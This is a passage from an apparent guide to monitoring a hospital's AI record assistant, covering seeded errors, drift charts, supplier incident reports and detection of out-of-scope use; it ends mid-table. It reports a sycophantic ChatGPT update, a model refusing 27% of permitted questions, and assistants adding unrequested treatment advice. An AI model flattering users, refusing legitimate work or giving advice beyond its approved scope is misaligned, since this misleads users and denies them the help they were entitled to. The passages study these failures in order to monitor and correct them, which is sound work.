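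Korom and colleagues also checked whether the measure was related to the quality of care. Independent physicians found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended in red for treatment and 33.6% of those that ended in green. But for the choice of tests, the error rates were about 29% and 31%, so a red alert there gave Penda almost no information about the quality of care. Overall, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

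*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, had less encouraging results. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians in the same network between April and July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. Clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions they had followed at least part of the advice, and a measure that counts only ignored alerts would miss these.

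Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it shows that giving good advice to a human decision-maker doesn't automatically improve results for patients.

If the hospital's software already compares the doses in a summary with the active medication list, the hospital could adapt Penda's measure by counting how often clinicians approve summaries with unresolved mismatches. Someone should review a sample of these approvals, as Penda did, in case the list is wrong rather than the summary.

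### Seeded errors

None of these signals directly measures how many errors reviewers catch, because the hospital doesn't know which answers were wrong. Auditors do find about 13 bad answers a month, and for summaries saved to the chart, the trace shows whether the clinician removed the error. But if clinicians removed it in 5 of 13 cases, the true share could be from 18% to 64%. To avoid this problem, the hospital puts known errors, called seeded errors, into some answers and counts how many the reviewers find.

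The planted errors should resemble the ones the assistant really makes. The hospital can create them by changing one fact in each of a set of correct answers, using its audits to choose which facts to change. The mix of obvious and subtle errors has a large effect on the measured catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If half of the planted errors are subtle, reviewers will catch 55% of them. But if four-fifths of the assistant's real errors are subtle, reviewers catch only 40% of those, and 312 errors a month get through instead of the 234 the hospital expects. Tests of AI systems that review scientific papers also show that detection depends on the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), detection generally rose as the planted errors became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in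 psychology papers, and the seven that no system found were all omissions.

Seeds must never reach a patient, so the safest place for them is a copy of the record system with fictional patients. But reviewers know it's a test and may check more carefully than usual. Seeding live work would be more realistic, but it is too dangerous for a tool that people consult for quick facts about real patients. Even if software blocked a seeded summary when the clinician tried to save it, the clinician might already have read a wrong dose on the screen and given a verbal order.

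A reviewer catches a seeded error by correcting it or rejecting the answer because of it. Fixing a comma in the same sentence doesn't count. The test also needs plenty of answers without errors, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automatic checker for research papers in two ways. The study injected 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see how many the checker found, and separately reviewed 316 of the checker's warnings about other papers to see how many were right.

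If reviewers catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% interval for their catch rate is about 50% to 69%, which corresponds to 160 to 260 missed errors a month. The hospital needs about 94 seeded errors before and 94 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%. It should spread these over many reviewers, because one who catches 6 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%.

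The hospital also has to decide how common the seeds should be. People tend to look less carefully for things they rarely find, so a test in which half the answers are wrong will probably make reviewers look better than they are. To match the real rate of 2.6%, a test with 94 seeds would need about 3,600 answers, which would take nearly 280 hours to review at 4.6 minutes each. With half the answers wrong, the test would take about 14 hours. Most hospitals will have to accept a test closer to the 14-hour one and treat the result as optimistic.

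Every seed needs a tag in the log so that it doesn't count towards the assistant's error rate or user ratings. Unell and colleagues could remove 11 deliberate tests from their data because the testers had left an agreed comment with each one. The hospital should tell staff about the programme in advance and reveal each seed as soon as the reviewer has finished with that answer.

### Objections to watching staff

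Clinicians have good reasons to dislike this monitoring. A log of who opened which source, and for how long, can easily be used to discipline them. It may also matter in court if a patient is harmed. Half of the British doctors in the *Ambient AI in primary care* survey were slightly concerned about their legal risk from AI scribes. Staff may respond by opening sources they don't read or making trivial edits, which would ruin the data and waste their time.

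The hospital can answer much of this objection by reporting results for departments instead of individuals, agreeing the rules with staff representatives, and barring managers from using the data in appraisals. It would lose little by doing so, because most individual results are too imprecise to be a fair basis for discipline. Penda gave clinicians their own rates, and many were surprised by how they compared with their peers. Such private feedback may help people improve, though the clinicians who most needed to improve did not sustain their progress.

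Another objection to seeded errors is that the employer is trying to trick staff. This objection is weaker if the employer tells staff about the tests in advance and discloses the seeded errors promptly, and airlines and other industries have long tested staff with simulated faults. A harder objection to answer is that monitoring shifts the blame for a faulty tool onto the reviewers who have to work with it. If clinicians miss 60% of errors because they have 30 seconds per answer, the fault lies with the hospital's staffing or its choice of tool. The hospital should therefore publish the review results next to workload figures and commit in advance to restricting the tool if reviewers can't keep up.

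The hospital could instead rely on review without measuring it. That would spare staff some monitoring, but they would be responsible for errors without the hospital knowing whether they can catch them.

### What helps reviewers catch more errors

Training alone seems to be a weak remedy, since the doctors in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a score based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The design can't separate the effect of the overall accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.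 A hospital that adopts such lights should also test what happens when a wrong answer gets a green light, because clinicians may check that answer even less than one with no light.

Explanations help only in some forms. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't solve the problem. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best when a model set out its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The difference may be explained by research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the answer easier than doing the task alone. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own answer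 first. Requiring this may suit diagnosis, but it would defeat the purpose of a record assistant, which clinicians use to avoid searching the record themselves.

For the hospital, the most promising change is to make checking faster. If the assistant showed the current medication list entry beside each dose, a reviewer wouldn't have to search for it. Suppose changes like this cut the average time needed to find an error from 5 minutes to 2.5. In Lijo's model, reviewers who spend only 2.6 minutes on an answer would then catch 64% of errors instead of 40%, and about 187 errors would get through each month instead of 312.

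Reviewers need a different aid for omissions, because a missing fact leaves nothing on the screen to check. Every summary could have fixed headings for the facts the auditors require, such as allergies and blood thinners, filled directly from the record. Reviewers would notice an empty allergy heading much more easily than a missing sentence, provided the assistant marks failed searches differently.

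## Detecting change over time

The hospital now calculates several numbers every month, including the error rate, the results for subgroups and the share of errors that reviewers catch. All of them will vary by chance. The hospital has to decide when a change is too large to be chance alone, and then whether the tool has changed or people are using it differently.

### Seven things that can drift

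| What drifts | Example | What shows it most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Doctors start asking for dose calculations | Share of requests of each type |
| People served | A new ward brings patients with longer records | Ward, age and record length of the patients |
| Documents | A department adopts a new note template | Planted questions and other retrieval measures |
| Prompt | The hospital tells the model to keep answers short | Reference set, run before and after |
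| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | Reference set, and the version field in the trace |
| Serving infrastructure | The supplier moves some requests to other hardware | Frequent reference runs and the supplier's notices |
| Checker | The model behind the checker changes | Old answers, graded again |

Changes in requests, patients and documents alter the tool's task, while changes in the prompt, model and infrastructure alter the tool itself. A change in the checker alters only how the tool is measured.

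The error rate can rise even if the tool handles every type of request as well as before. Suppose the hospital's assistant answers three types:

| Type of request | Error rate | Share at baseline | Share now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | 1% | 70% | 60% |
| Summarising a record | 5% | 26% | 28% |
| Calculating a dose | 15% | 4% | 12% |
| Overall error rate | | 2.6% | 3.8% |

Patients are worse off, so the hospital should act, but going back to last month's model wouldn't help.

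Dolin and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. In concept drift, that relationship changes. For example, a new guideline could change the correct answer to a question that doctors have asked for years.

### Reference sets

A reference set is a fixed list of test questions with known good answers, which the hospital reruns at intervals. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the results must come from the tool, the grading or chance. If the audited error rate rises while the reference results hold steady, the likely cause is a change in requests, patients or documents, though the tool may instead have become worse at something the set doesn't cover.

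The hospital can narrow down the cause by running each question two ways. In one run, the assistant searches a fictional patient's chart as usual. In the other, the software gives the model the right passages directly. If answers get worse only in the first run, the cause is probably retrieval. If they get worse in both, the cause is more likely to be the model, the prompt or the infrastructure.

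Comparing results question by question is more sensitive than comparing two overall scores. Suppose the hospital runs the same 200 questions before and after a system update, and 12 answers change from right to wrong while 3 change from wrong to right. If the update had made no difference, each of these 15 changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3.5% of the time. The hospital should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without an update.

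Reference sets become less useful over time. Users move on to new kinds of request, so good results on old questions are a weaker guide to current performance. Correct answers change when guidelines do. If staff adjust the prompt until the tool passes the reference questions, it will do better on those questions than on new ones, and suppliers may train later models on any questions that become public. A set can also become so easy that every model gets everything right, which hides small losses in quality.

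One remedy is to replace part of the set every few months with questions based on recent audited requests. The hospital should run both the old and new sets at each changeover, or it won't know whether a change in score comes from the tool or the questions.

### A panel for models that the hospital can't inspect

Laboratories check their instruments by repeatedly measuring samples with known values. Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied this idea to a chatbot by testing a reference set on ChatGPT 5.4. On each of 190 trials, the model had to imagine two items as solids of the same size and choose the harder one. The items included ten materials, from marshmallow to steel, and five ideas that come up in sensitive conversations, such as death, justice and kindness. A statistical model turned the choices into a scale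 on which marshmallow was 0 and steel 100. Death scored 87 and kindness 14.

A hospital can use the scale as a signature to compare with a later run, whether or not death is really "hard". ChatGPT chose the same item each time in all 64 pairs that it saw more than once. Changing the style or language of the prompt made no difference in a pilot, but a broader change to the wording of the task reversed 3 of 36 choices. A model on a local computer was less consistent and rated a polycarbonate sheet as harder than steel.

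The study shows that such a panel is feasible, but not that it detects drift. Harada ran it on ChatGPT in a single session on 25 March 2026 and never repeated it after an update. Nobody has shown that a shift on the hardness scale is associated with worse advice to patients. The perfect consistency could even be a weakness, because such stable answers may not change when the model gets worse at reading medication lists. The hospital would learn more from a panel of questions about fictional charts, though it could copy Harada in storing the exact prompts, their order and the raw answers.

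### Comparing one month's requests with another's

To detect a change in use, the hospital can sort requests into types and measure the distance between two months. A simple measure is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share now − share at baseline|

In the example with three types of request, it is ½ × (0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.10, so at least a tenth of requests would have to change type to turn one mix into the other.

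Categories chosen in advance can miss a new kind of request. Software can instead turn each request into numbers, as search tools do with passages, and compare the two months directly. Dolin and colleagues list a test called maximum mean discrepancy for such data. They warn that with so many numbers per request, a test needs larger samples and can easily miss real changes.

With simple categories, the hospital has the opposite problem of detecting changes that may be too small to matter. At 20,000 requests a month, a rise in dose calculations from 5% to 5.5% of requests would be statistically significant. A change in the mix of requests is a reason to check the error rate for the types that have grown, but it doesn't by itself show that patients are getting worse answers.

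### Control charts

A control chart plots a measure over time with limits that chance alone should rarely cross. The usual upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the hospital, p is 0.026 and n is 500, so the limit is about 4.7%. The chart signals a problem when auditors find 24 or more bad answers in a month. If the true rate stays at 2.6%, this will happen by chance about once in 24 years.

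Limiting false alarms this much makes the chart slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the error rate rises to 4%, the assistant gives 280 more bad answers a month, but the chart has only about a 21% chance of signalling in any one month. If the rate instead doubles to 5.2%, the chance is about 68%.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from month to month. With xₜ as the number of bad answers in month t, the hospital could calculate:

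Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 16)

The 16 is about midway between the 13 bad answers expected at baseline and the 20 expected at an error rate of 4%. The running total S rises after a month with more than 16 bad answers and falls after a month with fewer, but never goes below zero. Suppose the hospital investigates when S reaches 8. After months with 18, 19 and 21 bad answers, S is 2, then 5, then 10, so the hospital investigates in the third month, although none of the three monthly counts would have crossed the ordinary limit. A single month with 24 bad answers still triggers an investigation at once.

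Starting from a total of zero, the average waits are:

| True error rate | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (false alarm) | 24 years | 9 years |
| 4% | 4.8 months | 2.7 months |
| 5.2% | 1.5 months | 1.3 months |

The CUSUM detects a rise to 4% about two months sooner than the ordinary chart, and in those two months the assistant would have given nearly 600 extra bad answers. It helps much less when the rate doubles, because the ordinary chart already detects that quickly. Part of the gain comes from accepting more false alarms. If the hospital lowered the ordinary chart's limit to 22 bad answers, it would detect a rise to 4% in 2.8 months on average, but with a false alarm about every six years. Compared with that lower limit, the CUSUM detects the rise just as quickly, with about a third fewer false alarms.

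One false alarm in nine years is acceptable for one measure. A hospital that kept 20 such charts, for different departments and types of error, would get about two false alarms a year.

Both charts also depend on an accurate baseline. If the hospital measured 2.6% in one sample of 500 but the true rate was 3.2% all along, the CUSUM would signal in under a year on average, even though the rate had not changed. The hospital should base the limits on several months of audits, provided it has no sign of trouble in that period.

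### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the results. If the hospital tests its cumulative audit results at the 5% level every month, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 20% in the first year and keeps growing as testing continues.

An anytime-valid test limits the total risk of a false alarm however often someone checks the results. One version uses audited answers to compare two possible error rates, 2.6% and 5.2%. The hospital starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2 (0.052/0.026) after each bad answer and by about 0.973 (0.948/0.974) after each good one. If the true error rate is 2.6% or lower, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can check the score every day and stop the test as soon as it reaches 20.

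If the first month has 26 bad answers, the score rises from 1 to about 180, well past the limit. If it has 13, the score falls to about 0.016. These falls delay detection when the tool works well at first and deteriorates later. After six ordinary months, the score is so low that it would typically take more than five months at double the error rate to reach 20.

The CUSUM avoids this because its total can't go below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm. The hospital could also start a new anytime-valid test every month, though the 5% limit would then apply to each test separately. The CUSUM is probably the better choice for a monthly audit. The anytime-valid test suits the weeks after a model update, when the hospital knows the date a problem may have begun and wants an answer as soon as possible.

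### The case for formal testing

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor AI with formal tests whose error rates are known in advance. They describe current practice as manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. In their scheme, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin it chose beforehand, and then looks for the groups most affected.

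The margin keeps trivial changes from causing alarms, but it makes serious ones harder to prove. Suppose the hospital will tolerate a rise of one percentage point, to 3.6%. Auditors would have to find at least 26 bad answers in a month to show at the 5% significance level that the true rate is above 3.6%. If the error rate doubled, they would find that many in only about half of months.

Under this test, the tool also counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise. A cautious hospital might instead require evidence each month that the rate is still below 3.6%. With 500 audits, the tool would then need 10 or fewer bad answers to pass, and an unchanged tool would pass in only one month out of four. Neither test is wrong, but the hospital should know whether the tool passes or fails its test when the evidence is limited.

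Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal for predictive models doesn't yet cover problems specific to generative tools, such as changing prompts, answers that vary at random, invented content, and outputs that affect a tool's later inputs. Much of the method still applies once an auditor has marked each answer as good or bad, because the hospital can then test the error rate like any other. But the method doesn't produce those marks, and passing a test for one type of error isn't evidence about another. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, which is not true when several answers concern the same patient.

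### Monitoring capabilities or tasks

A hospital may use one language model for hundreds of tasks, so it has to decide what each chart should cover. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising monitoring around capabilities, which are general functions such as summarising, translating or extracting facts. All the tasks that use a capability would then share one set of results.

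An older prediction model, such as one trained to predict sepsis at one hospital, tends to get worse as the hospital's patients come to differ from those in its training data. A general language model wasn't trained on a defined group of patients, so hospitals can't assume the same steady decline. Its performance depends more on prompts, the surrounding software and whether its knowledge is up to date, and a fault in any of these can affect many tasks at once. Monitoring each task separately would be expensive and could miss faults the tasks share.

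Kellogg and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that uses a model for discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. Missing information is rare in each task, but the combined results show that it happens when the input is too long, so one fix works for all three tasks.

Pooling tasks in one control chart can greatly change the chance of detecting a rise in errors. Suppose the 500 monthly audits are spread evenly over three tasks with a baseline error rate of 2.6%, and the rate doubles in all of them. A chart for any one task has about a 25% chance of signalling in a given month, compared with 68% for the pooled chart. If the rate doubles in only one task, the pooled chart's chance falls to about 7%, while the chance for that task's own chart remains 25%.

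Pooling results across summarising tasks could have produced a good average that hid the wrongly added doses in Scout's discharge summaries. Clinicians found the problem while evaluating discharge summaries specifically. Scout's retrieval fault, by contrast, could have affected any task that relied on the same component.

Pooling also assumes that an error means the same thing in every task. Omitting an allergy from a discharge summary is serious, but wound care instructions for patients may not need to mention it. Kellogg and colleagues accept that the highest-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations that no human checks, still need their own monitoring. They also note that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that one fix may not work for every task.

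No study seems to have directly compared the two approaches in live use. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for peer-reviewed evidence on clinical AI after development and found only 18 eligible studies and reports, few of which monitored a live system. For now, a hospital can label each audited answer with its task and its capabilities, then chart the same grades both ways. This adds little work beyond handling the additional false alarms.

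### What suppliers' own accounts show

Suppliers have described several changes that made their products worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers changes to its programming assistant in spring 2026.

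| Supplier and problem | Start and fix | Duration | Main signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering update | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 days | User feedback and internal monitoring |
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong type of server | 5 August–4 September 2025 | 30 days | User reports |
| Anthropic: stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August–2 September 2025 | 8 days | User reports |
| Anthropic: fault in how the system chose words | Late August–12 September 2025 | About 18 days | User reports |
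| Anthropic: lower default reasoning effort | 4 March–7 April 2026 | 34 days | User reports |
| Anthropic: software repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March–10 April 2026 | 15 days | User reports |
| Anthropic: instruction to write shorter answers | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests during the investigation |

These suppliers had far more test data than any hospital, yet their routine tests missed most of the problems. OpenAI's update did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt it was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial users liked it.

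The server fault shows why a small problem is hard to detect. It initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the resulting complaints from the usual mix of feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the number of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

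A hospital's audits would have been very unlikely to detect the early fault, which affected 0.8% of requests. Even if every misdirected request had produced a serious error, the hospital's error rate would have risen only from 2.6% to about 3.4%, and its control chart would have had roughly a 6% chance of signalling that month. Exposure also depended on where a customer bought the model. The share of misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

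None of the three changes in 2026 altered the underlying model, and customers who used it directly through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected. The instruction to write shorter answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. A hospital can make the same mistake with its own prompt, so it should do a full reference run after even a one-line change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

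User complaints were therefore the most useful signal. Ratings are a poor way to measure an error rate, but a sudden rise in complaints can still show that something is wrong. However, complaints can mislead about the cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated weeks of reports that its programming assistant, Codex, had become worse. The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes in use also contributed to the decline, because users had started to connect more tools and more sessions had grown so long that the software had to summarise them, which made the model less accurate.

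In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer johnzfitch says even that investigation was incomplete. The account describes a fault in the Codex command-line program that shipped on 1 October 2025 and that johnzfitch reported in January 2026.

Slow changes can escape both tests and complaints for longer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No single answer looked alarming, and the company found the source only after a later model made the habit more obvious. One optional personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A hospital could use the same method to count words such as "possible" or "unknown" in its assistant's answers each month, by department and type of task, and investigate a sudden drop.

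A model's name doesn't always identify the version that is running. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, while Codex kept the July version under the same name. A monthly audit can also miss short faults. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records an incident on 14 August in which some answers were incomplete or malformed for about ten hours. The hospital would have to run a few reference questions every hour to detect such a fault while it is happening. It should also add the supplier's request number to every trace, so that it can look up the affected answers when the supplier publishes the dates.

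## Detecting use outside the approved scope

A change in the mix of requests may mean that people have started using the assistant for things the hospital never approved. The error rate doesn't reveal this, because an answer can be correct and still be out of scope. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that should only answer questions about setting up and using a clinical research platform. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, even a technically correct reply could break regulations or professional rules. The hospital can't use its 2.6% baseline to predict how often the assistant will make errors on untested tasks.

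### Turning the approval into testable conditions

To check requests against its approval, the hospital can split the approval into five conditions:

| Condition | What the hospital approved | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Clinicians who have completed the training | Account role and training record |
| About whom | Adult inpatients | Date of birth and admission status |
| For what task | Finding and summarising what the record contains, but not recommending treatment | The request and the answer |
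| From which inputs | The patient's own hospital record | Retrieved items, pasted text and uploaded files |
| With what consequence | A clinician checks the answer and makes any decision; nothing goes to patients | Where the user saved, copied or sent the output |

Software can check a user's role or a patient's age exactly, provided the hospital's records are right. Someone has to interpret the task, and the consequence may become clear only after the user has left the screen. Here are five requests from a trained doctor:

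| Request | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "When was her last chest X-ray, and what did it show?" | In scope | It asks for recorded facts about an adult inpatient |
| "Which antibiotic should I start?" | Out of scope | It asks for a treatment recommendation |
| "Summarise this admission" (the patient is 15) | Out of scope | The record belongs to a child |
| "Does anything in her record rule out a blood thinner?" | Borderline | The answer could be a list of facts or a verdict on treatment |
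| "Summarise his stay in plain English" | Borderline | The doctor may want it for herself or for the patient |

The ruling on the blood thinner question depends on the assistant's answer. Listing the patient's past bleeds and abnormal blood tests is only finding information, but concluding that the drug is safe is treatment advice. The plain-English summary is in scope if the doctor reads it to prepare for a ward round, and out of scope if she prints it for the patient. The hospital should write down such rulings, with reasons, so that auditors treat similar requests the same way.

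Auditors should classify answers as well as requests. If an assistant answers an ordinary question about a patient's medication and adds that the doctor should reduce a dose, only the answer is out of scope. If a doctor asks for treatment advice and the assistant declines, the request is out of scope but the answer isn't. The hospital should count these cases separately, because it can fix unrequested advice by changing the tool, while a refused request may show that users have misunderstood what the tool is for.

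### How use spreads beyond the approval

Some users knowingly use the assistant outside its approved scope. For example, a tired doctor may ask it for a dose recommendation because it is already open.

Perhaps more often, use widens gradually without anyone deciding that it should. A ward starts by summarising admissions, then asks for the summaries in the format of a discharge letter, and a few months later sends them out as letters with light edits. Each request looks much like the one before, so the hospital is more likely to notice the change from a trend in the types of request than from any single request.

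Untrained staff can also get access, for instance by using a colleague's open session or by remaining in an access group after changing jobs. Duke's security review found that one of Scout's access groups had grown to more than 500 users and needed a more scalable process for periodic review.

An output can also leave the setting where the hospital approved its use. If a doctor pastes a summary into a referral, the next clinic may treat it as the doctor's own account. The trace shows that the assistant wrote the summary, but may not show where it went. Software can search outgoing letters for long passages that match stored answers, but it will miss reworded text.

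Staff may also use tools the hospital hasn't approved. The assistant's log doesn't record this use, so the hospital needs other ways to detect it.

### Access rules, classifiers and clusters

An access rule checks facts about a request before the model runs, so the hospital can refuse any request about a patient under 18 or from an account with no training record. Such rules cost little to run and are predictable, but they have to match what was actually approved. Registered nurses were not eligible when Duke opened Scout across the health system, yet Yeh and colleagues counted 148 nurses with 5,349 tasks. Some had joined through earlier trials and kept their access, so a rule based on job title alone would have locked out authorised users.

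The simplest way to keep a model to its approved task is to instruct it to decline anything else. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models 21 narrow jobs, then asking them unrelated exam questions. Three large open models answered 12% of these questions on average, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 to 30% for Llama-3.3. A Mistral model refused nearly every unrelated question, but also refused 27% of in-scope questions. Newer models probably follow such instructions better, but an unrelated exam question is much easier to recognise than a request for treatment advice in a tool that routinely discusses medication.

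A request classifier is separate software that labels each request as in or out of scope. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a two-step design. A small classifier that takes little compute handles requests when its uncertainty is low and passes the rest to a language model, which either picks one of the most likely approved purposes or marks the request as out of scope. The developers needed only in-scope requests to train the language model, because they created negative examples by pairing a request with a list of purposes that didn't fit it.

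*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) warns that classifiers can wrongly reject some groups of users more than others. In the test by Lei and colleagues, the Mistral model accepted 73% of valid questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. The hospital should set the classifier's threshold using a representative sample of its own approved requests, and compare false rejections by role and language.

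A classifier checks for the kinds of misuse the hospital has already defined, and clustering can reveal others. Software groups requests with similar meanings and labels each group. A person then reads a few requests from any group that is new or growing. If 60 doctors have started to ask for letters supporting housing applications, their requests may form a group even though the hospital had not defined this use as misuse.

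Clustering works poorly for rare or varied misuse. If 200 out-of-scope requests serve 50 different purposes, the average group has four requests and may be merged into a larger one. Clusters also can't reliably show why someone asked. Rao and colleagues note this limitation in Anthropic's Clio. It also applies in hospitals, where a question about a child's dose could come from a doctor treating a child or one preparing a lecture.

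### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 200 of the hospital's 20,000 monthly requests are out of scope, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| In scope | 396 | 19,404 | 19,800 |
| All requests | 576 | 19,424 | 20,000 |

Only 180 of the 576 flags (31%) are correct. If the hospital blocked every flagged request, it would stop more than two legitimate questions, some of them urgent, for each one it meant to stop.

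Reviewing the flagged requests is more practical. Reading all 576 at a minute each would take less than ten hours a month and uncover 180 that were out of scope, while the random audit of 500 answers would contain only about five. The hospital still needs that audit to look for the 20 out-of-scope requests that the classifier misses, which may all be of a kind it can't recognise.

Better specificity would increase the share of correct flags more than better sensitivity would. Raising specificity from 98% to 99% would halve the false alarms to 198, and 48% of flags would then be correct. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% would find ten more out-of-scope requests but barely change the share of correct flags.

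Adding access rules improves detection overall but makes the classifier look worse. Suppose 80 of the 200 requests concern children or come from untrained staff, and access rules stop all of them. The classifier then finds 108 of the remaining 120 and still raises 396 false alarms, so only 21% of its flags are right. But the hospital now detects 188 of the 200 requests, up from 180 with the classifier alone.

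A language model could also check the flags before a person does. If it kept 95% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the false ones, the reviewer would read about 211 requests, of which 171 (81%) would be out of scope. The hospital would miss nine more out-of-scope requests as a result. It would have to measure these rates on its own requests, since the second model may well misclassify requests with the same wording as the first does.

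### What people asked Scout to do

Duke's study of Scout shows how hard it is to judge scope from a log. Between 10 September 2025 and 6 August 2026, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks in 37,002 patients' records. Yeh and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.6 Luna label each distinct prompt once, with separate labels for the purpose of the request, the operation and the form of the output. They then applied those labels to every task that used the prompt. They gave the model only the prompt, without the patient's record or Scout's answer.

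A physician developed the categories using 500 randomly chosen prompts and later reviewed a separate sample. The researchers dropped four other categories, including stage of care, because the model couldn't classify them reliably enough. The researchers did not estimate the sensitivity, specificity or overall accuracy of the labels they kept.

The model classified 92.5% of tasks as direct clinical care, but some of these may have been outside the approved scope. The model was instructed to choose direct care for any clearly patient-specific clinical request unless the prompt made another purpose explicit. A request for treatment advice would therefore count as direct care, although Scout's stated scope excludes diagnosis and treatment recommendations.

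By operation, users asked for summaries in 40.4% of tasks, for particular facts in 15.9%, for drafts or rewritten text in 15.7% and for structured data in 10.9%. The 14.7% that asked Scout to evaluate or derive something raise a more obvious question about scope, as do some smaller categories:

| Category | Tasks | Why it raises a question | Why it may not be a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate or derive | 11,794 (14.7%) | It includes risk assessments and recommendations | It also includes calculations and checks against a study's entry criteria |
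| Patient or external communication | 682 (0.8%) | An error could reach someone who can't check the record | A clinician may have checked and edited the text |
| Research or registry | 1,714 (2.1%) | Use of records for research may need separate permission | The project may already have it |
| Purpose unclear | 2,460 (3.1%) | Nobody can tell what the user wanted | Some prompts only make sense alongside an earlier question |

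The evaluation category is broad. One user asked Scout to work out a patient's ESI level, which emergency departments use to decide how urgently someone needs care. A wrong answer could leave a very sick patient waiting, even though an ESI level is neither a diagnosis nor a treatment recommendation. Other users asked Scout to review how well a patient was taking their medication. Based on the shares Yeh and colleagues report for each purpose, about 2,100 of the evaluation tasks were for research, quality checks or administration. Most of the other 9,700 were probably for direct care, but the published categories don't separate recommendations from scores.

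The communication figure is so small that classification errors matter a lot. If the model had wrongly given that label to 1% of the other tasks, it would have produced about 800 false cases, more than the 682 it reported. An error on a popular prompt would also add a false case each time someone reused the prompt. The 682 tasks include a request to write a medical exemption from school tests. The hospital in the worked example would count that as a breach, but Duke's published description of Scout doesn't rule out letters.

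Use also differed by role. Registered nurses asked for an evaluation in 43.4% of their tasks, about three times the overall share. They did more quality and administrative work than other groups, and the nurses with access were self-selected, so the higher share justifies reading some of their requests but isn't evidence of misuse.

### Duke's staged approval

Duke calls a saved Scout prompt a SmartTask, and its evidence requirements rise in four stages:

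| Stage | Users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
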